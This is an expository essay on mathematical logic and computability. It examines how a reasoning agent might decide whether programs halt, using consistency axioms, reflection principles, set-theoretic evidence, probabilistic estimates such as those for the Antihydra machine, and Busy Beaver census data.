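Never-halts axioms also have an advantage over other kinds of axiom. If PA is Σ1-sound and the agent adds a true never-halts axiom, the new theory is also Σ1-sound, because it is consistent with all the other true never-halts claims. A consistent axiom of this kind therefore cannot be used to prove a false halting claim. The agent has to check only that the axiom is consistent, although it may have no way of doing so.

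### Settling many machines with one axiom

A stronger axiom is more useful if the agent has reasons to accept it that do not come from studying M. For example, people who believe Con(ZFC) usually do so because of what they know about sets and because mathematicians have long used the axioms without finding a contradiction, not because they have watched ZFC's proof-search machine run. An agent that accepts Con(ZFC) can then apply it to machines that nobody has studied.

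Adding Con(ZFC) to PA is enough to prove every never-halts claim that ZFC proves. Suppose ZFC proves that M runs forever. PA then proves that this proof exists. PA also proves that if M halted, ZFC would prove that M halts and would therefore be inconsistent. PA + Con(ZFC) therefore proves that M runs forever. It also proves that ZFC's proof-search machine never halts, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. Adding Con(ZFC) thus settles every machine in the list of records, from O'Rear's 1,919 states down to Reshetnikov's 215, provided that the constructions are correct.

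An agent that is cautious about infinite sets could adopt PA + Con(ZFC) instead of ZFC. This theory is Σ1-sound if PA is Σ1-sound and ZFC is consistent, so the agent would not have to assume that ZFC itself is Σ1-sound. However, it would lose some of ZFC's always-halts theorems, including Goodstein's, which PA cannot prove even with every true never-halts axiom added. To keep these theorems, the agent has to trust ZFC for more than its consistency.

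Any theory F the agent accepts leaves the halting of some machines unsettled. Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* explains that F + Con(F) proves that the machine searching for contradictions in F runs forever, but one can then build a new machine that searches for contradictions in F + Con(F). The agent could add consistency statements one at a time, or accept a much stronger theory that settles many of these machines at once.

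The main stronger theories that set theorists propose add large cardinal axioms, which assert that enormous infinite sets exist. Meadows explains that if one such theory is consistent, the weaker ones usually are too, often for simple reasons. For example, every "measurable" cardinal is also "inaccessible", so if ZFC plus a measurable cardinal is consistent, then so is ZFC plus an inaccessible one. An agent that accepts that the stronger theory is consistent can conclude that the proof-search machines for both theories, and those for ZFC and PA, run forever.

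Many set theorists believe that, for any two natural extensions of ZFC, the consistency of at least one implies the consistency of the other. Meadows describes the evidence as essentially empirical, since there are many known cases and no accepted counterexample, although many comparisons remain open. Hamkins has given artificial counterexamples, which are pairs of extensions for which ZFC cannot prove that either theory's consistency implies the other's. An agent would have to judge the proof-search machines of such a pair separately.

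### Admitting anything not known to be inconsistent

A permissive agent might adopt any axiom that nobody has shown to be inconsistent with what it already accepts. If nobody has settled whether a program M halts, this policy allows the agent to add either "M halts" or "M never halts", but not both, and gives no basis for choosing between them.

Better knowledge of consistency would not fix this. Suppose an agent always knows whether a new axiom is consistent with its theory. It starts with PA, goes through all sentences in some order, and adds each one that it consistently can. If "PA's proof-search machine halts" comes before any sentence that implies its negation, the agent will add it. The agent will then reject the true claim that the machine never halts, which now contradicts its theory, and no later observation will reveal the mistake.

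The agent could avoid this by considering all the never-halts claims first. If PA is Σ1-sound, the agent would add exactly the true ones. Any later consistent addition would leave the theory Σ1-sound, because the theory would already contain every true never-halts claim. Every halting or always-halts claim that the agent then proved would be true.

No program can carry this out, since it would solve the halting problem. No program can even always choose correctly between a sentence and its negation. Assadi and Salehi prove that a safe choice exists: if T is Σ1-sound, then for every sentence, at least one of the sentence and its negation can be added while keeping T Σ1-sound. If both additions led to false halting claims, T alone would prove that at least one of the two programs halts, which is a false halting claim about a program that runs both until one halts. But when the sentence is "M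 halts", only the true option is safe, so a program that always found the safe option would solve the halting problem.

A real agent can assume that each machine runs forever, and drop the assumption if the machine halts. If it keeps running all the machines, it will eventually discover every false assumption. Until then, a single false assumption makes the whole theory inconsistent, so the agent could prove anything. Assuming that Marxen and Buntrock's five-state machine runs forever, for instance, would make the theory inconsistent until the machine halted. The agent therefore needs to record which assumptions each conclusion depends on, so that one false assumption does not discredit the conclusions that don't depend on it.

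## How far to extend the axioms, and on what evidence

An agent that accepts PA seems to have good reason to accept Con(PA) too, since it would be odd to rely on axioms while suspecting that they lead to a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to PA + Con(PA), and so on, and none of these steps requires a new idea about numbers or sets. Accepting a much stronger theory such as ZFC requires a different kind of evidence.

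### Does accepting a theory commit an agent to its consistency?

The philosopher Walter Dean uses the name "implicit commitment thesis" for the view that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory T is also committed to certain statements that the axioms do not prove. The usual candidates are reflection principles, which express that what T proves is true. The weakest is Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. Local reflection adds, for each sentence, the axiom that if T proves the sentence, then it holds. Uniform reflection is stronger. Halbach (2026) notes in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that, over PA, it amounts to the principle that if T proves a property of each number separately, then every number has it.

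The choice of principle matters for always-halts claims. PA proves that, for each starting number, PA has a proof that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0. With uniform reflection for PA, an agent can therefore conclude that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. An agent that adds only true consistency statements to PA can't reach this conclusion, however many it adds, because they are all never-halts claims.

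*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) defends the thesis for theories that a person has no mathematical grounds to doubt. The argument assumes that any reason to doubt a theorem is also a reason to doubt the axioms behind it. Suppose someone is certain of T's axioms but doubts local reflection for T, which says of each sentence that if T proves it, it is true. There would then have to be a plausible scenario in which T proves a false sentence. Some axiom of T would also be false in that scenario, but the person has no reason to think that any axiom could be false. So the person can be certain of local reflection too, and then of local reflection for the theory that adds it to T.

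Brauer's example of such a theory is Q, the fragment of PA without induction. The argument does not easily extend to theories that a person merely has good reason to believe, because it would then need the strong assumption that nobody can ever have good reason to believe an inconsistent theory. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, argues for the weaker conclusion that reflecting on a theory one accepts can give a warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief.

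Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive uniform reflection from two assumptions that look weak. They assume that rewriting a theory's axioms does not change a person's commitments if the proofs are easy to translate. They also assume that a person is committed to a general statement if one can prove that all its numerical instances are axioms.

For each particular n, T proves the statement "if n encodes a proof in T that M halts, then M halts". If n encodes such a proof, T proves that M halts, and if n does not, T proves that it doesn't. Adding all these instances to T's axioms therefore adds no new theorems, and so doesn't change the person's commitments. But the general statement is that if T has any proof that M halts, then M halts.

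The argument infers a general statement from all its instances, and some consistent theories become inconsistent if this step is allowed. For each number, PA + not-Con(PA) proves that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA, but the theory also proves that some number does. An agent that accepted this theory and reasoned as Łełyk and Nicolai describe would contradict itself.

Dean objects that someone's reasons for accepting a theory may not support anything stronger. William Tait holds that a finitist, who reasons only about finite objects, can accept primitive recursive arithmetic and nothing beyond it. Daniel Isaacson gives PA a similar special status. Nicolai and Piazza, in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, add the example of Edward Nelson, who doubted even that raising one number to the power of another always gives a number. They propose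 that some commitments come with accepting any theory, while others depend on the reasons for accepting it. Brauer replies that Tait's finitist has no description of the accepted theory as a whole, so the thesis does not apply, but concedes that Isaacson's view would defeat the thesis in its most general form.

Other critics reject the thesis more broadly. In *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2025), Heck examines a sample of the arguments for it and finds them wanting. Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". On his account, people who accept PA tend to assume that its axioms are true of some structure, piece together an informal proof that its theorems are true too, and then forget that they used the notion of truth, which PA does not contain. Halbach also describes a theory about truth that proves no false statements of arithmetic after any finite number of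 reflection steps, but becomes inconsistent later. All the reasonable-looking theories for which he shows this contain truth predicates. He is still looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent only after many rounds of local or uniform reflection.

An agent that cares about halting can avoid much of this dispute. If PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, then so are its theorems, and PA is consistent. An agent that is 99% confident in the axioms should therefore be at least 99% confident in Con(PA). It should also be at least 99% confident in PA + Con(PA), and in every theory reached by adding further consistency statements in this way finitely many times, because if PA's axioms are true, each added statement is true as well. This argument uses the notion of truth, as Halbach would point out, but an agent that asks whether a program really halts already has some such notion.

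If the agent believes only that T is consistent, the steps are less safe, because T + Con(T) may still be inconsistent. This happens, for example, when T is PA + not-Con(PA). Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that using a theory merely as an instrument brings weaker commitments than accepting it as a foundation. Even if many steps produce no contradiction, T may be wrong about halting. If ZFC is consistent, an agent can start with PA plus the false axiom not-Con(ZFC), add consistency statements at every finite stage, and never reach a contradiction.

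The forum post *Consistent extrapolated beliefs about math* considers where this process ends. If a program could list everything a person would eventually believe about the whole numbers, and those beliefs were consistent, they could not include a statement of their own consistency. The person would therefore have to stop adding consistency statements at some point.

### How Turing's names hide the answer

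In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing studied extending the axioms past all the finite stages. Stage 0 is PA, and each later finite stage adds the statement that the stage before it is consistent. Stage ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages, and stage ω+1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent. Turing proved that every true claim that a program never halts can be proved at stage ω+1, if one names the stage in the right way.

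Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that names matter because "stage ω is consistent" becomes a statement of arithmetic only when one specifies a program that lists that stage's axioms. Many programs produce the same list, and PA may be unable to prove that they do.

Suppose a machine M runs forever. We can name stage ω with a program that lists the finite stages one at a time while running M, and adds stage ω+1 itself to the list if M ever halts. (A standard construction allows this self-reference.) Since M never halts, the program lists exactly the finite stages, so it correctly names stage ω.

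Stage ω+1 can now prove by contradiction that M never halts. If M halted, the list would include stage ω+1, whose axioms include the joint consistency of everything on the list. The listed theory would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent, which contradicts that axiom.

An agent learns nothing about M from this proof. If M halted after a billion billion steps, someone could still write the same program and give the same argument, but the resulting theory would be inconsistent. The agent can know that the name is correct only if it already knows that M never halts, in which case it could have added "M never halts" as an axiom directly.

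Trying many names does not help, because a program that could always recognise the correct ones would solve the halting problem. No single correct name can work for every machine either. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) points out that such a name would give a consistent theory with listable axioms that proves every true never-halts claim, which is impossible. Turing recognised the problem, and Walsh quotes his remark that the theorem "as usual is of no value", since a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem obtained in this way would really assume Fermat's theorem.

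The same trick works without any infinite stages. Hamkins's *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2025) describes a "petulant" way to list ZFC, which lists the usual axioms but adds a contradiction if one turns up in some much stronger theory. If the stronger theory is consistent, this gives exactly the axioms of ZFC. Yet the statement that the petulant list is consistent is as strong as the statement that the stronger theory is. For this reason, Brauer restricts the implicit commitment thesis to axioms under a description that the person understands and accepts, so accepting ZFC in its usual form does not commit anyone to the consistency of the petulant list.

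### Feferman's theorem

Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every true statement of arithmetic, given suitable names. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. For each sentence, local reflection on a theory T adds the axiom "if T proves this sentence, then it holds". If T proves the sentence, T already proves the axiom. If not, the axiom follows from the true claim that a search for a proof of the sentence in T never halts. Under correct names, repeated local reflection therefore proves only what follows from PA and true claims that particular programs never halt, so it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

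Feferman showed that repeated uniform reflection proves every true statement of arithmetic if the stages of the repetition are named suitably. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), his proof uses reflection to simulate a rule that infers "every number has this property" from infinitely many proofs, one for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

One of the newer proofs by Pakhomov and colleagues makes it easier to see that the choice of order encodes the answer. For any statement of arithmetic, they construct a computable ordering of some of the whole numbers. This order is a well-order, meaning that it has no endless descending sequence, exactly if the statement is true. One can count stages along a well-order. Repeating uniform reflection along this order, with one extra stage, gives a theory that proves the statement. But to trust that theory, the agent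 has to know that the order is a well-order, which is the same as knowing that the statement is true.

The new results show that every true always-halts claim, however difficult, has a proof by uniform reflection at stage ω+1 under a suitable name. Stage ω is not always enough, whichever name one uses. The number of stages a claim needs therefore fails as a measure of its depth, a use Turing had considered.

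An agent could use only names that it can show to be correct. This is safe, but an agent that starts from PA and relies on ZFC to check the names will not reach Con(ZFC). If ZFC proves that an order is a well-order, it can also prove that repeated reflection along that order, starting from PA, gives only true statements of arithmetic. If one of those statements were Con(ZFC), ZFC would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. The agent therefore needs a stronger assumption to conclude that the 215-state machine runs forever.

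### The record of strong theories

The case for Con(ZFC) rests partly on the axioms' long record. Ernst Zermelo published the first version in 1908, and the axioms took roughly their present form in the 1920s. Mathematicians have since derived a vast number of theorems from them without finding a contradiction.

Other serious systems did not last nearly as long:

| System | Proposed | Who found the contradiction |
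|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's logical foundation for arithmetic | 1893 | Bertrand Russell, 1902 |
| Alonzo Church's first system of logic | 1932 | Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, 1935 |
| The system of W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | Rosser, 1942 |
| Reinhardt cardinals with the axiom of choice | 1967 | Kenneth Kunen, published 1971 |
| Per Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | Jean-Yves Girard, 1972 |

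Frege's system allowed any property to determine a collection. Russell considered the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. This collection is a member of itself if and only if it is not.

People found each of these contradictions within a decade, but they have found none in ZFC in about a century of much heavier use. That is good evidence that ZFC has no short contradiction, but weaker evidence that it has none at all, because people would not have found a contradiction whose shortest proof was enormously long.

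Reinhardt cardinals are a more direct warning about large cardinal axioms. Many of the stronger axioms assert that there is a map from the universe of all sets into part of that universe which preserves the truth of every statement about sets. Set theorists strengthen such an axiom by requiring the part to resemble the whole universe more closely. William Reinhardt proposed the natural limit, in which the map goes into the whole universe and still moves some sets. Kunen proved that the axiom of choice rules this out. The same idea that led to widely accepted axioms had therefore also led to an inconsistent one. (His proof does not show that Reinhardt cardinals are inconsistent with ZF alone.)

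Supporters of large cardinal axioms also point to the axioms' consequences. Robert Solovay and Saharon Shelah, for example, linked the consistency of an inaccessible cardinal to the measure-theory question of whether constructing a set of real numbers with no well-defined length requires the axiom of choice. Such connections show that the axioms matter outside the theory of large sets, but they are less convincing as evidence of consistency. Frege derived the basic laws of arithmetic from a system that turned out to be inconsistent. Logicians later found that a weaker principle, which seems to be consistent, was enough for the derivation.

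Only some consequences of an axiom matter to an agent that wants to know about halting. In *Meta-metamathematics*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, Shipman (2022) imagines civilisations with different set theories and asks what could change their minds. A civilisation that used ZF plus the axiom that every set is "constructible" could offer no new claims about whole numbers to support its view. One that used determinacy, an axiom about infinite games, would regard the consistency of certain large cardinals, known as Woodin cardinals, as established, and people could test this claim by looking for a contradiction. Shipman concludes that attention should go to axioms with new consequences of this kind, or at least with new consequences that do not vary between universes of sets.

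A few mathematicians have doubted PA itself. Nelson thought induction was circular because it says what the numbers are using properties that already refer to all the numbers. In September 2011 he announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, but Terence Tao pointed out an error within days and Nelson withdrew the claim. This is mild evidence that PA is consistent, since a capable logician had spent years looking for a contradiction without finding one.

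PA also has a consistency proof, which Gerhard Gentzen published in 1936. According to Walsh, nearly everyone regards its methods as acceptable even by finitist standards, except for the assumption that a particular order, called ε₀, is a well-order. Someone with Nelson's doubts about induction could doubt this assumption too, but the proof gives most people a reason to trust PA that does not depend on PA's record. No comparable proof is known for ZFC. When Walsh wrote in 2021, nobody had extended Gentzen's method even to full second-order arithmetic, which is much weaker than ZFC.

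### Do natural theories form a line?

Set theorists also cite as evidence the pattern that, for any two natural theories, the consistency of at least one seems to imply the consistency of the other. The theories then line up by consistency strength, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory.

This is surprising because large cardinal axioms come from different sources, including measure theory, graph colouring and infinitary logic. The set theorist John Steel speaks of "one road upward". If natural theories also agree about halting, as Meadows argues, an agent that moves to stronger theories will gain conclusions without having to retract any.

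Hamkins thinks the apparent linear order of large cardinal axioms by consistency strength may be an illusion. Set theorists created many of these axioms by strengthening earlier ones, so it is no surprise that those axioms fall in a linear order. Some natural comparisons also remain open, such as how one supercompact cardinal compares in consistency strength with two strongly compact ones.

Hamkins also argues that set theorists' usual methods could not reveal an exception. To show that neither theory's consistency implies the other's, one needs a model in which only S is consistent and another in which only T is. Certain proof-search machines must then halt in one model but not in the other. The usual methods of constructing models leave the whole numbers unchanged, so they cannot produce such a pair. The lack of known exceptions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

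Hamkins challenges the claim that all natural theories are ordered in a line by consistency strength, using examples he considers natural. A cautious person might list the axioms of ZFC but stop on finding a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, there is no such proof, so the list contains every axiom of ZFC. Yet the statement that the cautious list is consistent is strictly weaker than Con(ZFC). Using other stopping conditions, Hamkins produces infinitely many lists of the same axioms, and no list's consistency statement implies another's. These examples make little difference to an agent that accepts Con(ZFC), because Con(ZFC) implies that every such list is consistent.

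Even if large cardinal theories lined up perfectly by consistency strength, that would not be much evidence that they are consistent. An inconsistent theory also fits in the ordering, at the top, because the false statement that it is consistent implies everything. ZFC with a Reinhardt cardinal is inconsistent, for example, so it ranks above every consistent large cardinal theory.

The line is more useful for organising an agent's beliefs. If the agent knows that Con(T) implies Con(S), it should be at least as confident in Con(S) as in Con(T). Its confidence in consistency should therefore never rise as it moves from PA to ZFC and on to large cardinals. It can trust a conclusion about halting roughly as much as the consistency statement behind it, without having to pick a point on the line and treat everything below it as certain.

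### What pluralists can accept

Pluralists about sets think that several incompatible set theories can be equally legitimate. This view need not extend to halting, since set theories can differ on the continuum hypothesis without differing on whether any program halts. Shipman suggests that arguing about the continuum hypothesis could be like a religious dispute, because no computation or experiment would ever settle it. But a pluralist about sets can still hold that ZFC either has a contradiction or does not.

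Halbach maintains that claims about formulas and proofs are exactly as determinate as claims about numbers. If he is right, pluralists about arithmetic must also be pluralists about consistency. The choice between Con(ZFC) and its negation would then be partly a choice of language, and ZFC's long record without a known contradiction could not show that one of them is the truth. But pluralists, like everyone else, would have to give up ZFC if someone wrote out a contradiction in it.

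## Evidence about halting when there is no proof

An agent that adopts no new axioms can still gather evidence about whether a program halts by watching it run, working out what it is doing, or counting how often similar programs halt. This evidence never proves that the program runs forever, but it can make one answer much more likely than the other.

### How long the program has run

Suppose that before running a program, an agent gives probability h to the claim that it halts. Let S(t) be the probability that such a program takes more than t steps if it halts at all. If the program is still running after t steps, Bayes' rule gives

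P(halts | still running after t steps) = h·S(t) / (h·S(t) + 1 − h).

A program that never halts is certain to be still running, so the probability of halting can only fall as the run continues.

For five-state Turing machines, people know both h and S(t). According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, the computer-checked proof covers 181,385,789 machines, excluding those that duplicate others. Of these, 48,379,894 halt from a blank tape, so h is about 0.27. In an online comment, tsterin, a contributor to the project, wrote that the proof's first test runs each machine for at most 4,100 steps, and that only 183 halting machines needed a longer run. So if an agent picks one of the 181 million machines at random and the machine is still running after 4,100 steps, the probability that it will halt is 183 in 133,006,078, or about 1.4 in a million.

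Without such a count, the agent has to guess S(t), and the probability of halting depends heavily on that guess. Suppose h is 1/2 and the program is still running after a trillion steps. The probability that it will halt is now about one in a trillion if S(t) is 1/t, but about 2.4% if S(t) is 1/log₂ t.

The formula also assumes that the agent spreads all of h over ordinary halting times. An agent might instead give some probability to the sentence not-Con(PA), as an axiom that could be true, without dividing it among the steps at which PA's proof-search machine might halt. No run can reduce that probability, because PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent with the result of every finite run. To learn from running time, the agent has to take "M halts" to mean only that M halts at step 1, or step 2, or step 3, and so on.

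### Calude and Stay's theorem

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay (2008) pick an N-bit program at random and, separately, a time from a computable probability distribution. "Computable" here means that for any k, a program can calculate a time after which the total remaining probability is below 2^−k. They conclude that for any k, one can compute a time T such that a program still running at T will eventually halt with probability less than 2^−k.

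In their main example, they number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give time i the probability

ρ(i) = 2^−i / (t_i · Υ),

where t_i is the number of steps program i takes to halt and Υ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If program i never halts, ρ(i) is 0. This looks uncomputable, since it depends on which programs halt. But a program that has already run for t steps can add at most 2^−i/t to Υ, so running the programs long enough gives Υ to any accuracy. For this distribution, T only has to be larger than k − ⌊log₂ Υ⌋. An agent that waited about 20 steps longer than a fixed constant could therefore put the probability of halting below one in a million.

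That is far too strong to hold for real programs. The waiting time does not depend on the program's length or on what it does. The proof only adds up the probabilities of all times after T, and nothing connects the randomly chosen time to when the given program halts. For five-state machines, a bound of this form would be tiny after 4,100 steps, yet 183 of the machines still running then do halt. The theorem is evidence about a program only for an agent that already believes halting times follow the chosen distribution.

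No computable distribution can match the halting times of programs of every size. Suppose a program could compute the distribution of halting times for n-state machines, for every n. There are finitely many such machines, so the program could find a time T such that the probability of halting after T is less than one divided by their number. Then no n-state machine would halt after T, and running each machine for T steps would solve the halting problem.

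The longest halting time for n states therefore grows faster than any computable function of n, as Tibor Radó showed in 1962. For one to five states it is 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. For six states, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine, found in June 2025, that halts after about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. (10↑↑n is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below.) The number of steps in the next longest known run is a tower of about 11 million tens. A six-state machine that has run for a trillion steps may therefore still halt, but only after vastly more steps.

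Calude and Stay's second argument is based on how simply a halting time can be described. A program's halting time can be described as "the number of steps this program takes", so a short program can halt only at times that have short descriptions. There are finitely many such times, so a program still running after the last one will never halt. No program can compute that last time in general. But one can compute an earlier threshold, roughly 2^(2N) steps for an N-bit program, after which the program cannot halt at any time whose binary digits are random in a certain technical sense. Most times are random in this sense, so the times at which the program could still halt become vanishingly rare.

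There are only 2^N programs of N bits, so they have at most 2^N halting times, and the fraction of times that are halting times shrinks toward zero as the range of times grows. A program is therefore unlikely to halt exactly at a time picked at random from a long enough range, but this does not make it unlikely to halt eventually.

The threshold is also too large to reach in practice. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, for which the threshold would be about 2^7,000 steps. They point out that one could design a programming language in which a one-bit program tests the conjecture. This would make the threshold tiny without making the search any easier. The agent therefore also needs a reason to measure programs in one language rather than another.

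### Antihydra

An agent that understands what a program does can often do better than treating the program as a random example. The best-known case is Antihydra, a six-state machine. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, the machine in effect keeps a number x, which starts at 8, and a counter, which starts at 0. If x is even, the machine replaces it with 3x/2 and adds 2 to the counter. If x is odd, the machine replaces it with (3x − 1)/2 and subtracts 1 from the counter. It halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which happens once there have been more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

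| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The rules do not seem to favour even or odd numbers, so we can estimate the chance of halting by treating each value as a fair coin toss. Let r be the probability that the counter ever falls to one below its present value. With probability 1/2, it falls immediately. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall by one three times. So

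r = 1/2 + r³/2.

The positive solutions are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, which is about 0.618. The counter rises by half a point per step on average, so r is the smaller solution. To get from n to −1, the counter has to fall by one a total of n + 1 times, which has probability r^(n+1).

At the start, this gives a 62% chance that Antihydra halts. The first three values are all even, which raises the counter to 6 and lowers the chance to 3.4%. People have now followed the sequence for 2^38 steps, about 275 billion, and the counter has passed 2^37, so the estimated chance of halting is below 10^−28,000,000,000.

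Even so, as of late October 2026 nobody had proved that Antihydra runs forever. The values of x grow like powers of 3/2, and mathematicians have long been unable to prove that the fractional parts of such powers are evenly spread. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, credits the mathematician John Conway with the term "probviously true" for claims that are obvious on probabilistic grounds but very hard to prove.

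An agent should not adopt this tiny number as its own probability that the machine halts, because the number is correct only if the values behave like coin tosses. The agent should worry more about that assumption being wrong than about a lucky run of tosses. If it gives a probability of one in a thousand to a hidden pattern that eventually makes the machine halt, it must give halting at least that probability. Running the machine for longer justifies a lower probability only if it provides evidence against such a pattern.

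This kind of reasoning has failed before because of hidden patterns. Consider a program that searches for positive whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³ and halts if it finds them. When x and y are around N, there are about N² pairs to try, and about one in N² numbers of the size of x³ + y³ is a cube. If sums of two cubes were cubes only by chance, there would be roughly the same number of solutions each time N doubled, so the program would halt with probability 1. But mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that there are no solutions. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* also warns that bad probabilistic models can predict that a machine halts with probability 1 when it provably never halts.

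Chance can also mislead an agent that considers many machines. The five-state champion in effect generates a sequence of numbers and halts at the first one that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. A random sequence would last about three numbers, but the champion's lasts 15. Only about one random sequence in 300 gets that far, but such a long run is unsurprising in a machine singled out for running longer than 48 million others. For Antihydra, this kind of selection hardly matters, because its estimated chance of halting is tiny even after allowing for all the six-state machines.

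### Conway's unsettleable problems

Conway went further in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013), arguing that some such claims are true but have no proof. One of his examples replaces 2k with 3k, 4k + 1 with 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 with 3k − 1. Starting from 8, this gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, ... The rule is reversible, so the sequence either returns to 8 or never repeats a number. A program could generate the sequence and halt if 8 reappears. The rule multiplies even numbers by 3/2 and odd numbers by about 3/4, so if the two are equally common, the numbers grow by a factor of about 9/8 every two steps. Once they are large, a return to 8 looks very unlikely.

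Conway thought that the sequence never returns, that there is no proof of this, and that there is no proof that there is no proof. Roughly, he argued that the claim is true only because the odds favour it, and that a proof would need a reason beyond the odds. He had already shown in 1972 that no program can settle all games of this kind, because some of them simulate arbitrary programs. If ZFC is consistent, it must therefore leave some of these games open, but that does not show that this game is one of them.

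It is also risky to conclude that there is no reason because none is visible. Skelet #1, a five-state machine, behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps. It then repeats a pattern of 8,468,569,863 steps, shifted along the tape each time, so it never halts. Someone who followed its first 10^50 steps could easily have decided that it had no pattern. An agent that only wants to bet on whether a program halts can accept Conway's estimate without deciding whether a proof exists.

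### Can there be rules for heuristic arguments?

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn estimates like the one for Antihydra into a general method. "Independence" here means statistical independence, not independence from axioms. They start from the rule that an agent who knows the probabilities of A and B, but nothing about how A and B are related, should multiply the two probabilities to estimate the chance that both hold.

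The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number around N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating x and x + 2 as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and so infinitely many in all. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with all other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. Assuming independence would also predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. The method therefore gives probability 1 to a false claim until someone points out this connection between x and x + 1.

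Christiano and colleagues want an estimator, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. The guess should change when someone supplies an argument that undermines an assumption of independence. They list six properties the estimator should have, including that it respects proofs, ignores irrelevant arguments, and does not depend on the order in which it receives the arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. They do not expect every valid argument to improve the guess, since one argument may reveal a correlation while the argument that would cancel it is still missing.

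Simple rules are not enough for estimating whether a program halts. An estimator that gave each step the same small, independent chance of being the last would give every never-halts claim probability 0, because the program would have to get past infinitely many steps. The estimate for Antihydra avoids this because it accounts for the rising counter, which makes halting less likely as the run goes on.

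Neyman's dissertation, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), continues the project under the name "deductive estimation". It notes that heuristic arguments are common in mathematics, such as Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam's 1971 argument for Fermat's Last Theorem, but that few people have tried to formalize the rules behind them.

In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman conjectured a precise version of the idea that when something in mathematics would be an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The conjecture concerns a certain property that random circuits almost never have. Every circuit with the property should have a short explanation that a fast program can check, while 99% of random circuits should have no explanation that passes the check. The explanation need not be a full proof. If the same idea held for programs, Antihydra could halt now only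 for a reason that someone could in principle point out. But it could run forever for no particular reason, as Conway thought possible, because running forever is what one would expect.

### Counting similar programs

The five-state census gives an agent a starting probability, but the right number depends on what else the agent knows about the machine. The proof applies a series of tests that can each show that a machine never halts. One looks for a pattern that repeats, either in place or shifted along the tape. Another, called the n-gram test, collects the short strings of symbols that could appear near the machine's position and checks that none of them leads to a halt. These tests never wrongly clear a machine that halts, so each failure to clear a machine makes halting more likely:

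| What the agent knows | Machines that halt | Machines that never halt | Chance of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it has five states | 48,379,894 | 133,005,895 | 27% |
| It is still running after 4,100 steps | 183 | 133,005,895 | 1.4 in a million |
| The loop test also fails | 183 | 6,011,796 | 1 in 33,000 |
| The n-gram test also fails | 183 | 6,654 | 2.7% |

The chance of halting is almost 20,000 times higher in the last row than in the second, although the machine has not run any longer. Most machines that never halt run forever for simple reasons, so an agent that has ruled those reasons out can no longer rely on the overall count. Of the 6,654 non-halting machines left at the end, 13 needed individual proofs.

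There are about 33 billion six-state machines, counted the same way. According to BusyBeaverWiki, 608 of them remained undecided on 30 October 2026, if machines known to behave equivalently are counted as a single machine. The number was 1,326 at the end of 2025 and 1,458,704 in May 2023. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the faster progress in September 2026 to AI solvers. Without merging equivalent machines, the October count was 1,303.

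BusyBeaverWiki lists 20 cases, 19 single machines and one family of 16 related machines, whose halting depends on a problem like the Collatz conjecture. Heuristic estimates suggest that nine, including Antihydra, run forever, that ten eventually halt, and that the last has about a 2/5 chance of halting. An agent that picked one of these cases at random should therefore give it roughly even odds of halting. People have run all the undecided machines for at least 10^13 steps, but this does not show that nearly all of them run forever, because the machines that probably halt would do so only after an enormous number of steps.

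The known machines whose halting is independent of ZFC have at least 215 states, and people designed them to behave as they do, so a count of how many small machines halt gives very little evidence about them.

### Guessing first and correcting later

An agent can also aim to be right eventually, without estimating any probability. In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied what a program can work out if it may change its answer a finite number of times. For halting, one simple method is to guess "never halts", run the program, and switch to "halts" if it stops. This method changes its answer at most once per program, and its final answer is always right.

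The method needs no new axioms, because the agent does not use "M never halts" as a premise in proofs. It also works for machines that the agent's theory cannot settle. For example, if ZFC is consistent, the agent will be right from the start about the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. But the agent cannot always tell whether a guess of "never halts" is final, because that would solve the halting problem.

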